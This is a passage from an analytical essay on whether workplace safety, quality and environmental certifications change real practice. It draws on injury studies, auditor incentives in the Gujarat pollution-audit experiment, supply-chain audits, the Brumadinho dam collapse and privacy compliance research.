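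The Canadian audit scores are more useful for testing whether certification is ceremonial, because scores on a purely ceremonial audit would be unrelated to injury rates. Among certified firms in Alberta, those with lower audit scores had higher injury rates. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports the same pattern in British Columbia's construction industry, with a clear difference between firms that barely passed with 80% and those scoring 96% or more. Six of the audit's 14 parts accounted for most of the difference. Link2Build, a construction news site, lists them as hazard assessment, training, inspections, investigations, emergency preparedness and records. An audit can therefore detect real differences between firms, even if it misses a good deal.

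This was not true of Alberta's smallest employers, those with up to ten workers, who have a simpler certificate. Neither holding the certificate nor scoring well on its audit had any detectable link with injuries. Audit scores clustered near 100%, so an insurer can learn almost nothing from them.

### Quality and environmental certificates

ISO 9001 covers quality rather than safety, but orderly work might prevent accidents as well as defects. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, followed nearly 1,000 matched companies in California. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business, and the surviving adopters' sales, employment and average earnings grew faster. Their injury rates declined slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not.

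Sales and jobs could have grown even if the certificate did nothing except attract customers, so the injury result is the better test, but it is weak. Uncertified companies also failed more often. If the ones that failed were the most dangerous employers, the uncertified companies that remained were safer than the original group, and the comparison would understate what ISO 9001 did for safety.

The evidence on ISO 14001 is more divided. Potoski and Prakash based their finding of better legal compliance on about 3,700 American facilities. Their *Covenants with weak swords* (2005) examined emissions at more than 3,000 major sources of air pollution and found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. King and colleagues, by contrast, found that certification added little beyond having an environmental management system, according to Yin and Schmeidler (2009),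 in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*

Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Suppose a typical plant emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant with no management system, 85 with an uncertified system and 84 with a certified one. A researcher who compares certified plants with plants that have no system finds a 16-tonne benefit, while one who compares them with plants that run an uncertified system finds a one-tonne benefit. Both are right, but the first measures the combined effect of the system and the certificate, and the second measures only what the certificate adds. King and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with the practices being useful, and it fits their earlier observation that many firms had the practices first and certified later to show them to buyers.

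Yin and Schmeidler also cite studies that made similar comparisons and reached opposite conclusions, so the choice of comparison does not fully explain the mixed results. Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, review a similarly mixed literature, including Barla's 2007 study of pulp and paper mills in Quebec. They suggest that the effect may depend on how much a facility pollutes to begin with. Heavy polluters may certify to reduce public pressure and avoid inspections, and certification may then do little to reduce their emissions.

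All these firms chose to certify, so some hidden difference between them and other firms could explain the results. Laws in fourteen American states in the 1990s avoided much of this problem by requiring plants that used toxic chemicals to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risk. Like ISO 14001, the laws required planning rather than a particular result, but they were mandatory. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compared about 31,000 plants inside and outside these states and found a measurable positive effect on environmental performance. The states chose to pass the laws and may have differed from other states in other ways, but the finding is still good evidence that a planning requirement can change what plants do, even when they did not volunteer for it.

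### Studies that found no clear safety benefit

The largest study that critics of OHSAS 18001 can cite comes from Spain. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues used a national survey, published in 2010, in which interviewers asked managers at 5,147 firms about accidents over the previous two years.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
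| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

In a simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms, only the difference in deaths was statistically significant. After allowing for industry and size, certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents, but the model explained less than 5% of the variation between firms. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues conclude that certification is only loosely connected with safety, and that many firms may have adopted the standard mainly as a symbol.

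The fatality figures probably rest on very few deaths. They are averages of each firm's own rate, so one death in a ten-person firm counts as 100 per 1,000. Eleven such firms among the 1,898 certified ones would account for almost all of the certified firms' average of 0.59 per 1,000.

The share of certified firms in the sample, 37%, is suspiciously high, since Lo and colleagues report only 56,251 OHSAS 18001 certificates worldwide in 2009. The survey deliberately oversampled large firms, which certify more often. But Spain had about 38,000 firms with at least 50 employees, and if 37% of those alone were certified, they would have held a quarter of the world's certificates. Some managers may have counted a different kind of safety audit. The survey also took place only once, so it cannot show whether firms improved after certifying. These problems make it weak evidence of what certification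 does, though it is still useful for seeing which industries certify.

In *The consequences of ISO 45001*, Joo and Baek (2023) matched 652 certified manufacturing workplaces in South Korea with 652 uncertified ones of the same size. Safety representatives at the certified workplaces gave higher ratings to management's leadership on safety and to workers' participation, but the numbers of injuries and deaths did not differ significantly. Joo and Baek suggest that firms often use the certificate more as a symbol than as a tool, though they also think the better internal climate may reduce accidents later.

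Joo and Baek's data are too limited to support the symbolic reading, although it fits Meyer and Rowan's theory well. Certified workplaces averaged 0.24 injuries a year and uncertified ones 0.33. This 27% difference is larger than the 20% in the American study, but it was not statistically significant because more than 60% of the workplaces had fewer than 50 employees and most had few injuries or none, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The result is compatible with both no effect and a substantial one.

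### How weak implementation affects the average

Most of these studies treat all certified sites alike, although interviews have found everything from manuals that staff ignore to systems they use every day. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, separated ISO 14001 facilities by how well they had implemented the standard. Facilities with high-quality implementation performed better environmentally than uncertified ones, but those with low-quality implementation did not. The low-quality group lowered the average enough that certified facilities as a whole performed no better than uncertified ones.

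This could explain why studies of the same standard disagree. A sample will show a benefit if many of its systems are well implemented, but not if many exist only on paper. But the plants that implemented the standard well may simply have been well run, and might have polluted less even without it. Separating good implementers from bad ones therefore brings back the selection problem that matching was supposed to reduce.

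In 2005 and 2006, Yin and Schmeidler sent a survey to 3,196 American holders of ISO 14001 certificates, asking them to rate how far they had integrated the standard into daily operations. The 356 usable replies give a rough idea of how common weak implementation is.

| Integration into daily operations | Share of facilities |
|---|---|
| To a large or very large extent | About 40% |
| To a medium extent or less | About 32% |
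| Little or none (included in the row above) | Almost 11% |

Most respondents were environmental managers, who have reason to make the system look good, and only about one in eight certificate holders replied. Both facts suggest that weak implementation was more common than the survey indicates.

On average, facilities that scored one point higher on the five-point integration scale rated their own environmental improvement about 0.2 points higher, also on a five-point scale. The difference was about 0.3 points for "performance management", meaning setting specific goals, measuring progress and checking whether the facility meets them. ISO 14001 largely let each facility decide how much of this to do. So following the procedures may not be enough, and facilities may gain at least as much from checking whether the procedures work.

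The same person usually rated both the system and its results, though, and a manager who is proud of the system will probably rate its results generously. Yin and Schmeidler had planned to use government records of toxic releases instead, but most respondents left out the number needed to find their facility in the records. The survey also included no uncertified facilities, so it cannot show how much weak implementation lowers the average.

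Ferrón Vílchez (2017), in *The dark side of ISO 14001*, makes the stronger claim that facilities which behave symbolically are more likely to certify. The data come from an OECD survey of 1,961 manufacturing facilities in seven countries. A facility counted as symbolic if its manager called corporate image a very important reason for environmental practices and reported recent improvement in at most two of five areas, which included solid waste and wastewater.

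In the raw figures, 154 of the 645 certified facilities (24%) were symbolic by this definition, compared with 381 of the 1,316 uncertified ones (29%). The paper's opposite conclusion comes from a statistical model that holds constant how many improvements a facility made and how much its manager cared about image. In that model, the odds of being certified were 1.69 times as high for symbolic facilities as for others. Ferrón Vílchez mistakenly converts this into a 62.84% increase in the probability of certification. An odds ratio of 1.69 would raise a 30% chance of being certified to about 42%.

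The definition of "symbolic" also does not closely match decoupling. A facility whose staff follow every procedure would count as symbolic if it had made all its improvements five years earlier and its manager cared about image. The survey shows that roughly a quarter of certified facilities combined a strong interest in image with little recent improvement, but it does not show that their procedures went unused.

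### What an average effect implies about ceremony

Suppose the American estimate is right and OHSAS 18001 certification reduces injuries by 20% on average. That does not mean that every certified site became 20% safer. If paper systems change nothing, and sites would otherwise have similar numbers of injuries, then

average reduction = share of real systems × reduction at sites with real systems

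Several combinations produce the same 20%.

| Reduction at sites with real systems | Share of systems that are real | Share that exist only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | 80% | 20% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 20% | 80% |

Since a site cannot prevent more than all of its injuries, at least a fifth of the systems must be real. This rules out the claim that certification is nearly always ceremonial, at least for this standard in the United States, but many systems could still exist only on paper. For ISO 14001, 32% of facilities reported only medium or weak integration. If the same share of safety-certified sites gained nothing, the other 68% would need a reduction of about 29% to produce the average, which is large but not absurd.

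An average effect of zero would be just as ambiguous. It could mean that nobody follows the procedures, or that everybody follows them and they do not work.

Whether selection matters depends on who is using the certificate. A buyer who wants a safe supplier benefits if certified firms are safer, even if they were equally safe before they certified. The American study supports this use, since safer workplaces certified and then improved further. A government that offers certified firms cheaper insurance gains nothing from rewarding them for what they already did, so its case depends on certification itself improving safety, which is harder to establish.

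The average is less useful to a buyer choosing a single supplier. If half the certified systems are followed in practice and reduce injuries by 40%, the buyer has an even chance of picking a supplier whose certificate made no difference, and the average doesn't show which suppliers those are.

### What data would settle the question

The most useful study would combine injury records with direct observation of practice. Researchers would need injury records for several years before and after certification, preferably from hospitals or insurers as well as employers. They would also need to visit the sites and record how often people follow the main procedures, before anyone knows the injury figures. The comparison group should include sites that run a similar system without a certificate, so that researchers can separate the effect of the practices from that of the certificate.

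Selection would still be a problem unless the order of certification were random. A large buyer that planned to require certification from 600 suppliers but could help only 300 a year could choose the first group by lottery and compare injuries in the two groups before the second group started. To test whether practice is what matters, it could also randomly choose some certified suppliers to receive extra help using their systems. If both daily practice and safety improved at those sites, the usual explanation that better firms implement better would not apply.

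Such a study could measure common injuries fairly well. By a standard calculation, researchers need to record about 640 injuries to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 20% reduction, and more if sites differ widely. At 8 injuries per 100 workers a year, roughly 9,000 workers would have that many injuries in a year. Deaths are much harder to study because they are rare. At 4 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, the same test would require nearly 18 million workers for a year. Explosions and other disasters that most sites never experience would require even more.

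## What an outside auditor can and cannot see

Buyers and regulators can't judge a single site's precautions against disaster by counting its disasters, so they rely on someone, usually an outside auditor, to inspect the precautions. The signalling argument for certificates therefore depends on how likely the auditor is to detect a safety system that exists only on paper.

### Preparing as if for an exam

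In *ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (2012), Boiral drew on 60 interviews about ISO certification and found that organizations prepared for audits much as students prepare for exams. They could predict many of the questions and left much of the tidying until shortly before the visit, and some cheated. Commercial ties between auditors and clients also made the audits easier to pass.

A company can choose its auditor, so an auditor who fails a client may lose several years of fees to a more lenient competitor. Boiral's interviews are good evidence that companies prepare for audits at the last minute and sometimes cheat, but they cannot show how often companies fool auditors.

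Some companies get certificates without being audited. *Faking ISO 9001 in China* (Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral, 2019) reports interviews with 40 quality managers, consultants and auditors. They described counterfeit certificates, made by changing the company's name on a real one, and certificates from unaccredited firms that might consist of "a man with a printer". Most thought companies more often got a genuine certificate for a system that existed only on paper. Around 70% said that auditors might renew a certificate without visiting the company. The researchers found some interviewees through others, so these answers are a poor guide to how common the practices are.

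### What a sample of records can catch

Even an honest auditor sees only a sample. Suppose the software company makes 1,000 risky changes a year. For 20 of them, nobody filled in a review form. For another 300, a second engineer reviewed the change only after its release and put the true date on the form. The auditor picks 20 of the 1,000 changes at random.

| What the auditor does with the 20 changes | What it could uncover | Chance of finding at least one case |
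|---|---|---|
| Checks that each has a completed form | Missing forms | 33% |
| Checks that each has a completed form | Late reviews | 0% |
| Compares each form's date with the release log | Late reviews | 99.9% |

If the auditor samples 20 changes, the chance of picking at least one without a form is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. To raise it to 90%, the auditor would have to ask for about 110 forms. Reading more forms would never reveal the late reviews, because the late forms are complete. Comparing the dates on 20 forms with the release log would give a 1 − 0.7²⁰, or about 99.9%, chance of finding a late review. Comparing only three would give a 66% chance.

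These figures assume that the auditor picks changes from the release log. An auditor who picks from the folder of forms will not come across a change that has no form. The team could also write the 20 missing forms in the week before the visit, which would reduce the 33% to zero. It could backdate the late forms too, and to detect this the auditor would need the log of who opened the code and when.

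### Changing who hires and pays the auditor

Better methods help little if the auditor would rather not report the result. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the auditor no longer depends on the client. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution on three visits a year and sent a report to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. A plant could not use the same audit firm for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Auditors evidently often skipped some of the required measurements.

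*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept hiring and paying their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely the original readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

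Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to back-check a sample of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors there.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

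Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors apparently preferred to report readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, which would attract less attention than very clean results.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system. A firm that filed misleading reports for one client could file fairly accurate ones when someone other than the client chose it, paid it and checked its work, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

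Plants in the reformed system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The drop came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think the extreme readings were real.

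However, more accurate audits did not bring many plants within the law. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, probably because they faced the harshest penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure notices or orders to cut off a plant's utilities. For plants less than 50% over the limit, fewer than 10% of its actions were this severe, so those plants had little to fear even from an accurate report.

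Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms only as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, but only at plants in the reformed system. This suggests that the bonus helped, although the researchers did not randomize it separately. They also argue that each part depends on the others. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take a higher fee without doing more. With back-checks alone, plants would still choose their auditors, so auditors would still have a reason to seem lenient. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking the measurements.

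The reform seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at around $1,300 per plant and tentatively valued the benefits at $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

### Which auditors report more violations

Large international brands often require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct and have auditors check that they do. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzes 16,795 such audits, which one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked compliance with rules on matters such as child labour, wages and emergency exits, and found an average of 6.5 breaches per audit. The paper compares audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories do not explain its results.

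| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| An auditor had visited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The supplier or its agent paid, not the buyer | 8% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | About 5% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Best-trained member had taken one more course | 2% more |
| Visit was unannounced | No clear difference |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, but each extra year of experience added less than the one before. A graduate degree made no clear difference, while training in skills such as spotting a manipulated payroll did. Auditors told the researchers that most factory workers were women and spoke more openly to other women, but the study does not establish that this explains the gender difference.

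The 8% gap between supplier-paid and buyer-paid audits is not directly comparable to the seemingly larger effects in Gujarat, because the two studies measured different things. Duflo and colleagues compared auditors' reports in Gujarat with independent measurements, while Short and colleagues compared auditors with one another. Suppose buyer-paid auditors report half of the violations in a factory and supplier-paid auditors report 8% fewer, or 46%. A study like Short's could detect that difference but not that both groups missed about half of the violations. The buyer also usually decided who would pay, so even a supplier-paid auditor probably had some reason to satisfy the buyer.

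Unannounced audits found only about 0.2 more violations on average than audits announced several weeks ahead, a difference that could be chance. Notice should matter most for things managers can change quickly. Short and colleagues mention a Pakistani factory that burned down in 2012, weeks after auditors had certified it to SA8000, a standard for working conditions. The fire killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits. A manager can unlock a door for an audit in a minute, but adding a missing exit takes much longer, and a false payroll may deceive even an auditor who arrives without warning.

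### A dam that auditors declared stable

An auditor can easily see a locked exit on the right day, but the condition of a dam depends largely on material inside it, and judging that may require the owner's data. In January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho owned by the Brazilian company Vale, killing 270 people. The Brazilian Report notes that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as safe four months earlier. Unlike an ISO certificate, this declaration concerned the safety of a particular structure, so it should have been a better guide to the danger.

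The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) alleged in a civil complaint that Vale had manipulated dam safety audits since 2016 and obtained fraudulent stability certificates. The SEC also accused Vale of concealing information from its auditors and removing those who threatened its ability to obtain certificates. Vale denied the allegations (Insurance Journal, *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety*, 2022) and settled the case in 2023.

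The courts have not settled who was responsible for the certificate. Almost 1,200 people affected by the collapse have taken legal action against TÜV SÜD in Germany. In June 2026, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice was considering requests that could invalidate the criminal case (Costa, 2026, *Brumadinho*). Engineers who attested to the dam's stability are due to give evidence in Munich (Nascimento, 2026, *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*). Their testimony may clarify TÜV SÜD's role.

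A careful auditor who certifies thousands of dams will probably be wrong about one eventually, so a collapse after an audit does not by itself prove that the audit was bad. But if the SEC's allegations are right, better engineering judgment would not have been enough, because an owner that controls the data and can replace the auditor can keep looking until someone signs. This is much the same problem as in Gujarat, but the consequences were far worse.

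### Why a weak audit may still be useful

Supporters of auditing can accept much of this and still argue that audits do good. People behave differently when they know someone will look, even if the auditor misses a lot, and an announced visit gives a site a deadline for repairs. A company that fixes its machine guards every spring for its May audit has better guards than one that never fixes them.

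The benefit could be large where practice drifts slowly. Suppose the share of late reviews at the software company rises by 3 percentage points a month, and the team returns to punctual review just before each annual audit. The share reaches 36% before the next audit but averages only 18% over the year. Without audits, nearly every review would be late within three years. The audits help in this example even if the auditor never detects a late review. But if the team prepares only by completing the forms, the share of late reviews keeps rising and only the paperwork improves.

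A one-off repair is most useful when it lasts. A new emergency exit will still be there months later, but an engineer who reviews code on time during audit week can stop the following Monday.

The supply-chain audits provide some evidence of improvement. On average, auditors reported 0.9 fewer violations on a factory's second audit than on its first, 2.2 fewer on its third and 2.8 fewer on its fourth. The comparison accounts for returning auditors and for follow-up visits that looked only at earlier problems, so neither easily explains the decline. Factories may have corrected faults, but they may also have learned what auditors look for and become better at hiding violations. Short and colleagues had no independent measurements to distinguish between these explanations.

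The link between audit scores and injuries in Alberta also supports the defence. The Gujarat experiment is less helpful here because it compared two kinds of audit and had no group of unaudited plants. Even the unreliable old audits may have restrained some polluters.

### How far the Gujarat results apply to certificates

The audit design with the strongest evidence is the one tested in Gujarat, which combined independent assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks, and added a bonus for accuracy in the second year. The evidence for having the buyer pay, sending new auditors and training auditors better is weaker, because no one randomized those features and the researchers counted only the violations that auditors reported. The supply-chain study gives little reason to expect much from unannounced visits alone, though they are sensible.

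ISO certification has the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat audits, but its auditors' conclusions are harder to check. Two engineers who measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar readings unless the plant has changed, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a management system is "effectively implemented". A back-check that contradicts the first auditor would therefore be weaker evidence against that auditor. Accreditation bodies already send assessors to watch some certification audits, but auditors have good reason to be more careful when they know they are being watched.

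Back-checks would work better on narrower questions. After an audit of the software company, a second auditor could pick 20 changes from the release log and compare the dates again. If the first auditor had reported no late reviews and the second found six, their disagreement would be about facts. Certifiers could try this on a random fifth of their audits, as in Gujarat, without first agreeing on what makes a whole system effective.

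Such a test would show whether engineers review changes on time, but not whether their reviews catch faults. One possible solution, which the economist David Rahman proposes in a theoretical paper cited by Duflo and colleagues, is for an employer to occasionally change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it. The software company could plant a few known faults in changes awaiting review and count how many the reviewers find. This is practical for faults that the company can remove before release, but a mine owner cannot safely weaken a dam to test an inspector.

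Duflo and colleagues followed their reform for only two years. They warn that the people doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors, in which case the back-checkers would need to be checked too.

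## Which conditions keep procedures and practice together

Better audits make it harder to hide a gap between procedures and practice, but some organizations follow their certified procedures even when audits are poor. Iatridis and Kesidou (2018), in *What Drives Substantive Versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, interviewed managers at 45 certified manufacturers in and around Athens during the Greek economic crisis, when the state had little money for enforcement. One owner said of the audit: "I called her to come, she came, got her money, got my certification." About 65% of the firms used ISO 14001 only symbolically, but the other 16 used it in their daily work. All 45 were in the same region and faced the same slump, so weak outside checking cannot explain why they differed.

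### Customers who check, and customers who want a certificate

Customers can do some of the checking themselves. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, surveyed 172 ISO 9000-certified suppliers in China. They argued that a supplier decides how thoroughly to carry out the standard by considering what its customers want, what they would notice and how they would respond. Suppliers implemented the standard better when their customers cared about implementation, monitored them and seemed likely to punish lapses. More capable suppliers also implemented it better.

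This fits the signalling model, where the badly run site in the earlier example stopped faking once its chance of being caught passed 20%. If an auditor has a 10% chance of exposing the paper system and a customer's own visit has an independent 12% chance, the combined chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.88, or just under 21%, which is above that threshold.

The Greek interviews suggest that whether firms follow the standard in practice depends heavily on what their customers ask for. Twenty-eight managers described pressure from certified business customers or competitors to get the certificate, and they treated it as a formality. Eight others wanted to sell abroad, where buyers had stopped trusting Greek companies, and all eight used the standard in daily work. One of them said that foreign partners constantly assessed the firm's performance, so it could not ignore the standard. Iatridis and Kesidou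 classify access to foreign markets as an internal motive, but this manager describes outside pressure from customers who check, so outside pressure does not always lead firms to treat the standard as a formality.

Some evidence points the other way. Todaro, Testa and colleagues, in *Antecedents of environmental management system internalization*, cite an earlier survey in which pressure from shareholders, suppliers and banks was associated with real use of environmental systems, but pressure from clients was associated with symbolic use. The two results would agree if those clients wanted only a certificate, which they may have, but we would need to know what they asked for to tell.

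The Chinese survey has a different weakness, because demanding customers may have chosen suppliers that already followed their own procedures, in which case the customers' visits did not improve compliance.

### Why the firm wanted the certificate

The other eight Greek firms that used the standard in daily work had hoped to cut costs, raise productivity or increase profits. If none of them were also among the exporters, which seems likely given the total of 16, the pattern is very clear.

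| Motive | Firms | Used the standard in daily work |
|---|---|---|
| Access to foreign markets | 8 | 8 |
| Lower costs, higher productivity or profit | 10 | 8 |
| Neither | 27 | 0 |

The link between a firm's motive for adopting a system and its use of that system is probably less clear-cut than it appears. The researchers learned about both from the same interview, and a manager whose system works well is likely to say that the firm wanted it for good business reasons. Using a system can also create the motive that later seems to explain its use, as Walgenbach's German interviews suggested.

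To pass the Greek test of real use, a firm had to answer yes to every question about planning, doing, checking and correcting, so one admitted lapse could make it count as symbolic. But firms proved their answers with documents, including the kind of records that external auditors see, and the software company with the Friday forms could have produced those. Senior auditors had also encouraged the firms to take part, which may have led some to exaggerate.

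Firm size may also explain part of the pattern. Eleven of the 19 medium-sized firms (58%) used the standard in daily work, compared with five of the 26 small firms (19%). Most medium-sized firms had a three-person department for this work, while in most small firms one person did it without an official title. A small firm may want a working system but have nobody with time to run it.

Todaro and colleagues looked for the same kinds of influence in a much larger sample, surveying environmental managers at 457 companies in 16 EU countries in 2017. Most belonged to EMAS, an EU scheme that requires a public environmental statement and a check of legal compliance as well as a management system. The survey measured operational use by asking whether the company trained and audited its suppliers and rehearsed environmental emergencies, and strategic use by asking whether top managers took part in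 the system and acted on its results.

Companies reported more operational and strategic use where the manager thought that local residents and local government cared about the environment, and where the manager personally cared about it. The effects were small. One extra point of local concern, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 0.17 points more operational use. All the factors together explained only 6% of the variation in operational use and 7% to 8% of the variation in strategic use. The same manager answered every question, which may have inflated even these small associations.

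Managers who gave priority to business benefits did not report more use of either kind. This fits poorly with the Greek finding, in which firms that expected savings nearly all used their systems. The two studies asked different questions, however. The Greek managers explained why their firms had certified, while those in the larger study ranked general objectives for environmental practices. Still, the larger study does not support the idea that firms will use a system if they expect to profit from it.

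A firm's willingness to seek certification may matter more than its particular goal. *The longitudinal effects of the ISO 9000 certification process on business performance* found that organizations that sought certification willingly, with a broad set of objectives, were more likely to report better performance. It also found that customer pressure was the main reason for seeking certification. A firm can certify because a customer insists and still decide to benefit from the system, so firms can't be divided neatly into the pressured and the willing.

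### What the law adds

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had formally committed to policing themselves. Those that had were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor history of compliance were less likely to follow through.

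Commitments tended to be sincere where regulators used surveillance and empty where they made threats. Short and Toffel explain this by arguing that threats can undermine an organization's own wish to comply. But the threats may instead have affected which facilities signed. A reluctant facility has little reason to promise anything until a regulator threatens it, and then it promises in order to be left alone. If that happened here, a regulator who stopped making threats would get fewer empty promises but no more real compliance. Under either explanation, self-regulation works worst at the facilities that regulators most need to change.

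Governments also reward certification, for example with simpler permits. Todaro and colleagues found no link between managers' satisfaction with these benefits and how much their companies used the certified system. They suggest some firms may adopt it symbolically to get the benefits. That is plausible, but satisfaction with a benefit is a poor measure of whether it attracted the firm.

A reporting law can work by changing who inside the company has to attend to the matters it covers. From the 2017 financial year, an EU directive required large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees to report on environmental and social matters. Försterling, Jastram and Venturelli conducted 31 interviews for *How Governmental Regulation Shapes Micro-Institutional Coupling in the Field of Corporate Sustainability*, starting with companies covered by the directive and later adding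 consultants and auditors.

Sustainability managers who had rarely dealt with the supervisory board now answered its questions, because the board had to approve the report. One manager said of the department, "We are simply being taken more seriously." Boards hired auditors to examine the reports, and colleagues elsewhere in the company took more care to provide accurate information.

These changes are useful and resemble what supporters of certification say it does for quality staff. But Försterling and colleagues use "coupling" to mean that parts of an organization respond more to one another. A sustainability department can talk to the board every month while the factories carry on as before. Earlier analyses they cite found that the law led to many more reports but that the information in them was rather poor. The interviewees also had some interest in the law's success, since it raised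 the standing of sustainability managers and brought work to auditors. The comparison of American plants in states that did and did not require planning for toxic risks is still better evidence that a legal duty changes practice.

### Engineers and who writes their procedures

Engineering is a hard case for all these conditions, because customers and regulators seldom see individual design decisions. In *Standardizing Knowledge Work*, Sandholtz (2016) returns to a comparison from the 2012 article *Making Standards Stick*. It covers design engineers in two divisions of the same corporation, both of which obtained ISO 9000 certification. Engineers in one division resisted the standard work practices and became cynical about them, while those in the other adopted the practices as their own and still follow them voluntarily, often with enthusiasm. Sandholtz uses the comparison to argue for "homegrown"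 standards, which a group develops from its own work instead of importing.

A customer could not have told the two divisions apart by their certificates. The engineers in both had the same employer, occupation and external standard, so none of these can explain the difference. But with only two divisions, anything else that differed between them, such as an unpopular manager or a tighter schedule, could have contributed.

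Procedures written by the people who follow them could stay closer to practice because those people know the work. The software company's engineers know that most risky changes go out at night, so they would not write a rule that depends on a reviewer who works days. Alternatively, people may feel bound by rules they proposed. If knowledge explains the effect, a quality department that spends a month watching the engineers could write an equally good rule. If commitment explains it, that rule would still fail, and even a rule the engineers wrote themselves should weaken as they leave and new engineers inherit it.

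Rules that employees write themselves may also be easier to follow because they require less. Suppose the engineers require review before release only for changes to the payment system and allow a week to review everything else. Compliance would probably rise. The engineers might have chosen sensibly because they know where the danger lies, or they might have exempted the reviews they find boring. The release log would look the same in both cases, so the company would have to compare how many faults reached customers before and after the change.

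Rules written for an auditor can go unused in daily work. German firms arranged their manuals for auditors, so staff had little reason to open them. In the Bulgarian organizations that Georgiev and Georgiev studied, managers deliberately ignored some of the requirements they had adopted. Writing workable rules would have taken more effort at the start but would have given customers an accurate account of what the organizations do.

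Naveh and Marcus (2004), in *When does the ISO 9000 quality assurance standard lead to performance improvement?*, drew on a case study of a telecom company and a survey of 1,150 North American companies. They conclude that to improve performance, companies need to assimilate the standard, by using it in daily practice, and to go beyond it. For the software company, assimilation would mean reviewing every risky change on time, and going beyond would mean using the reviews to learn which kinds of change cause faults, then changing the design or the rule.

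This answer covers what happens once people use the standard, but not how to get them to use it. Companies that are good at absorbing new methods might also have improved with a different standard or none. Going beyond the standard does suggest that one reason engineers may accept a procedure is that they learn something they want to know from it. A review needs less enforcement if it regularly catches embarrassing bugs than if it only produces a form.

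### Privacy rules that do not reach the designers

When one group in a technology company writes the privacy rules and another designs the product, the design may take little account of privacy. In *Privacy on the Ground*, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan described chief privacy officers who pushed their companies to take privacy seriously. The legal scholar Ari Waldman later asked engineers and other technologists how they thought about privacy when they designed products, and also studied lawyers who draft privacy notices. Waldman reported in *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) that privacy barely figured in design.

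Both accounts could be true of one company. A privacy officer may sincerely build a strong programme, with policies and training, but the people who decide what data an app collects may hardly encounter it. Boiral found a similar difference between quality enthusiasts and other employees.

In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman extended Lauren Edelman's work on equal-opportunity law, arguing that companies' privacy policies, impact assessments and audit records come to count as compliance whether or not they protect anyone. This claim is stronger than the finding about designers. Interviews can show that such documents sometimes have little influence on a product, but not how often this happens or whether the same products would have been worse without them.

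Waldman's evidence is a reason to try moving the privacy decision to the point where engineers choose what data to collect, but it doesn't show whether this would work. Engineers who handle privacy themselves might take it more seriously, or they might treat it only as a matter of security and leave out other privacy concerns.

### Tools and delay

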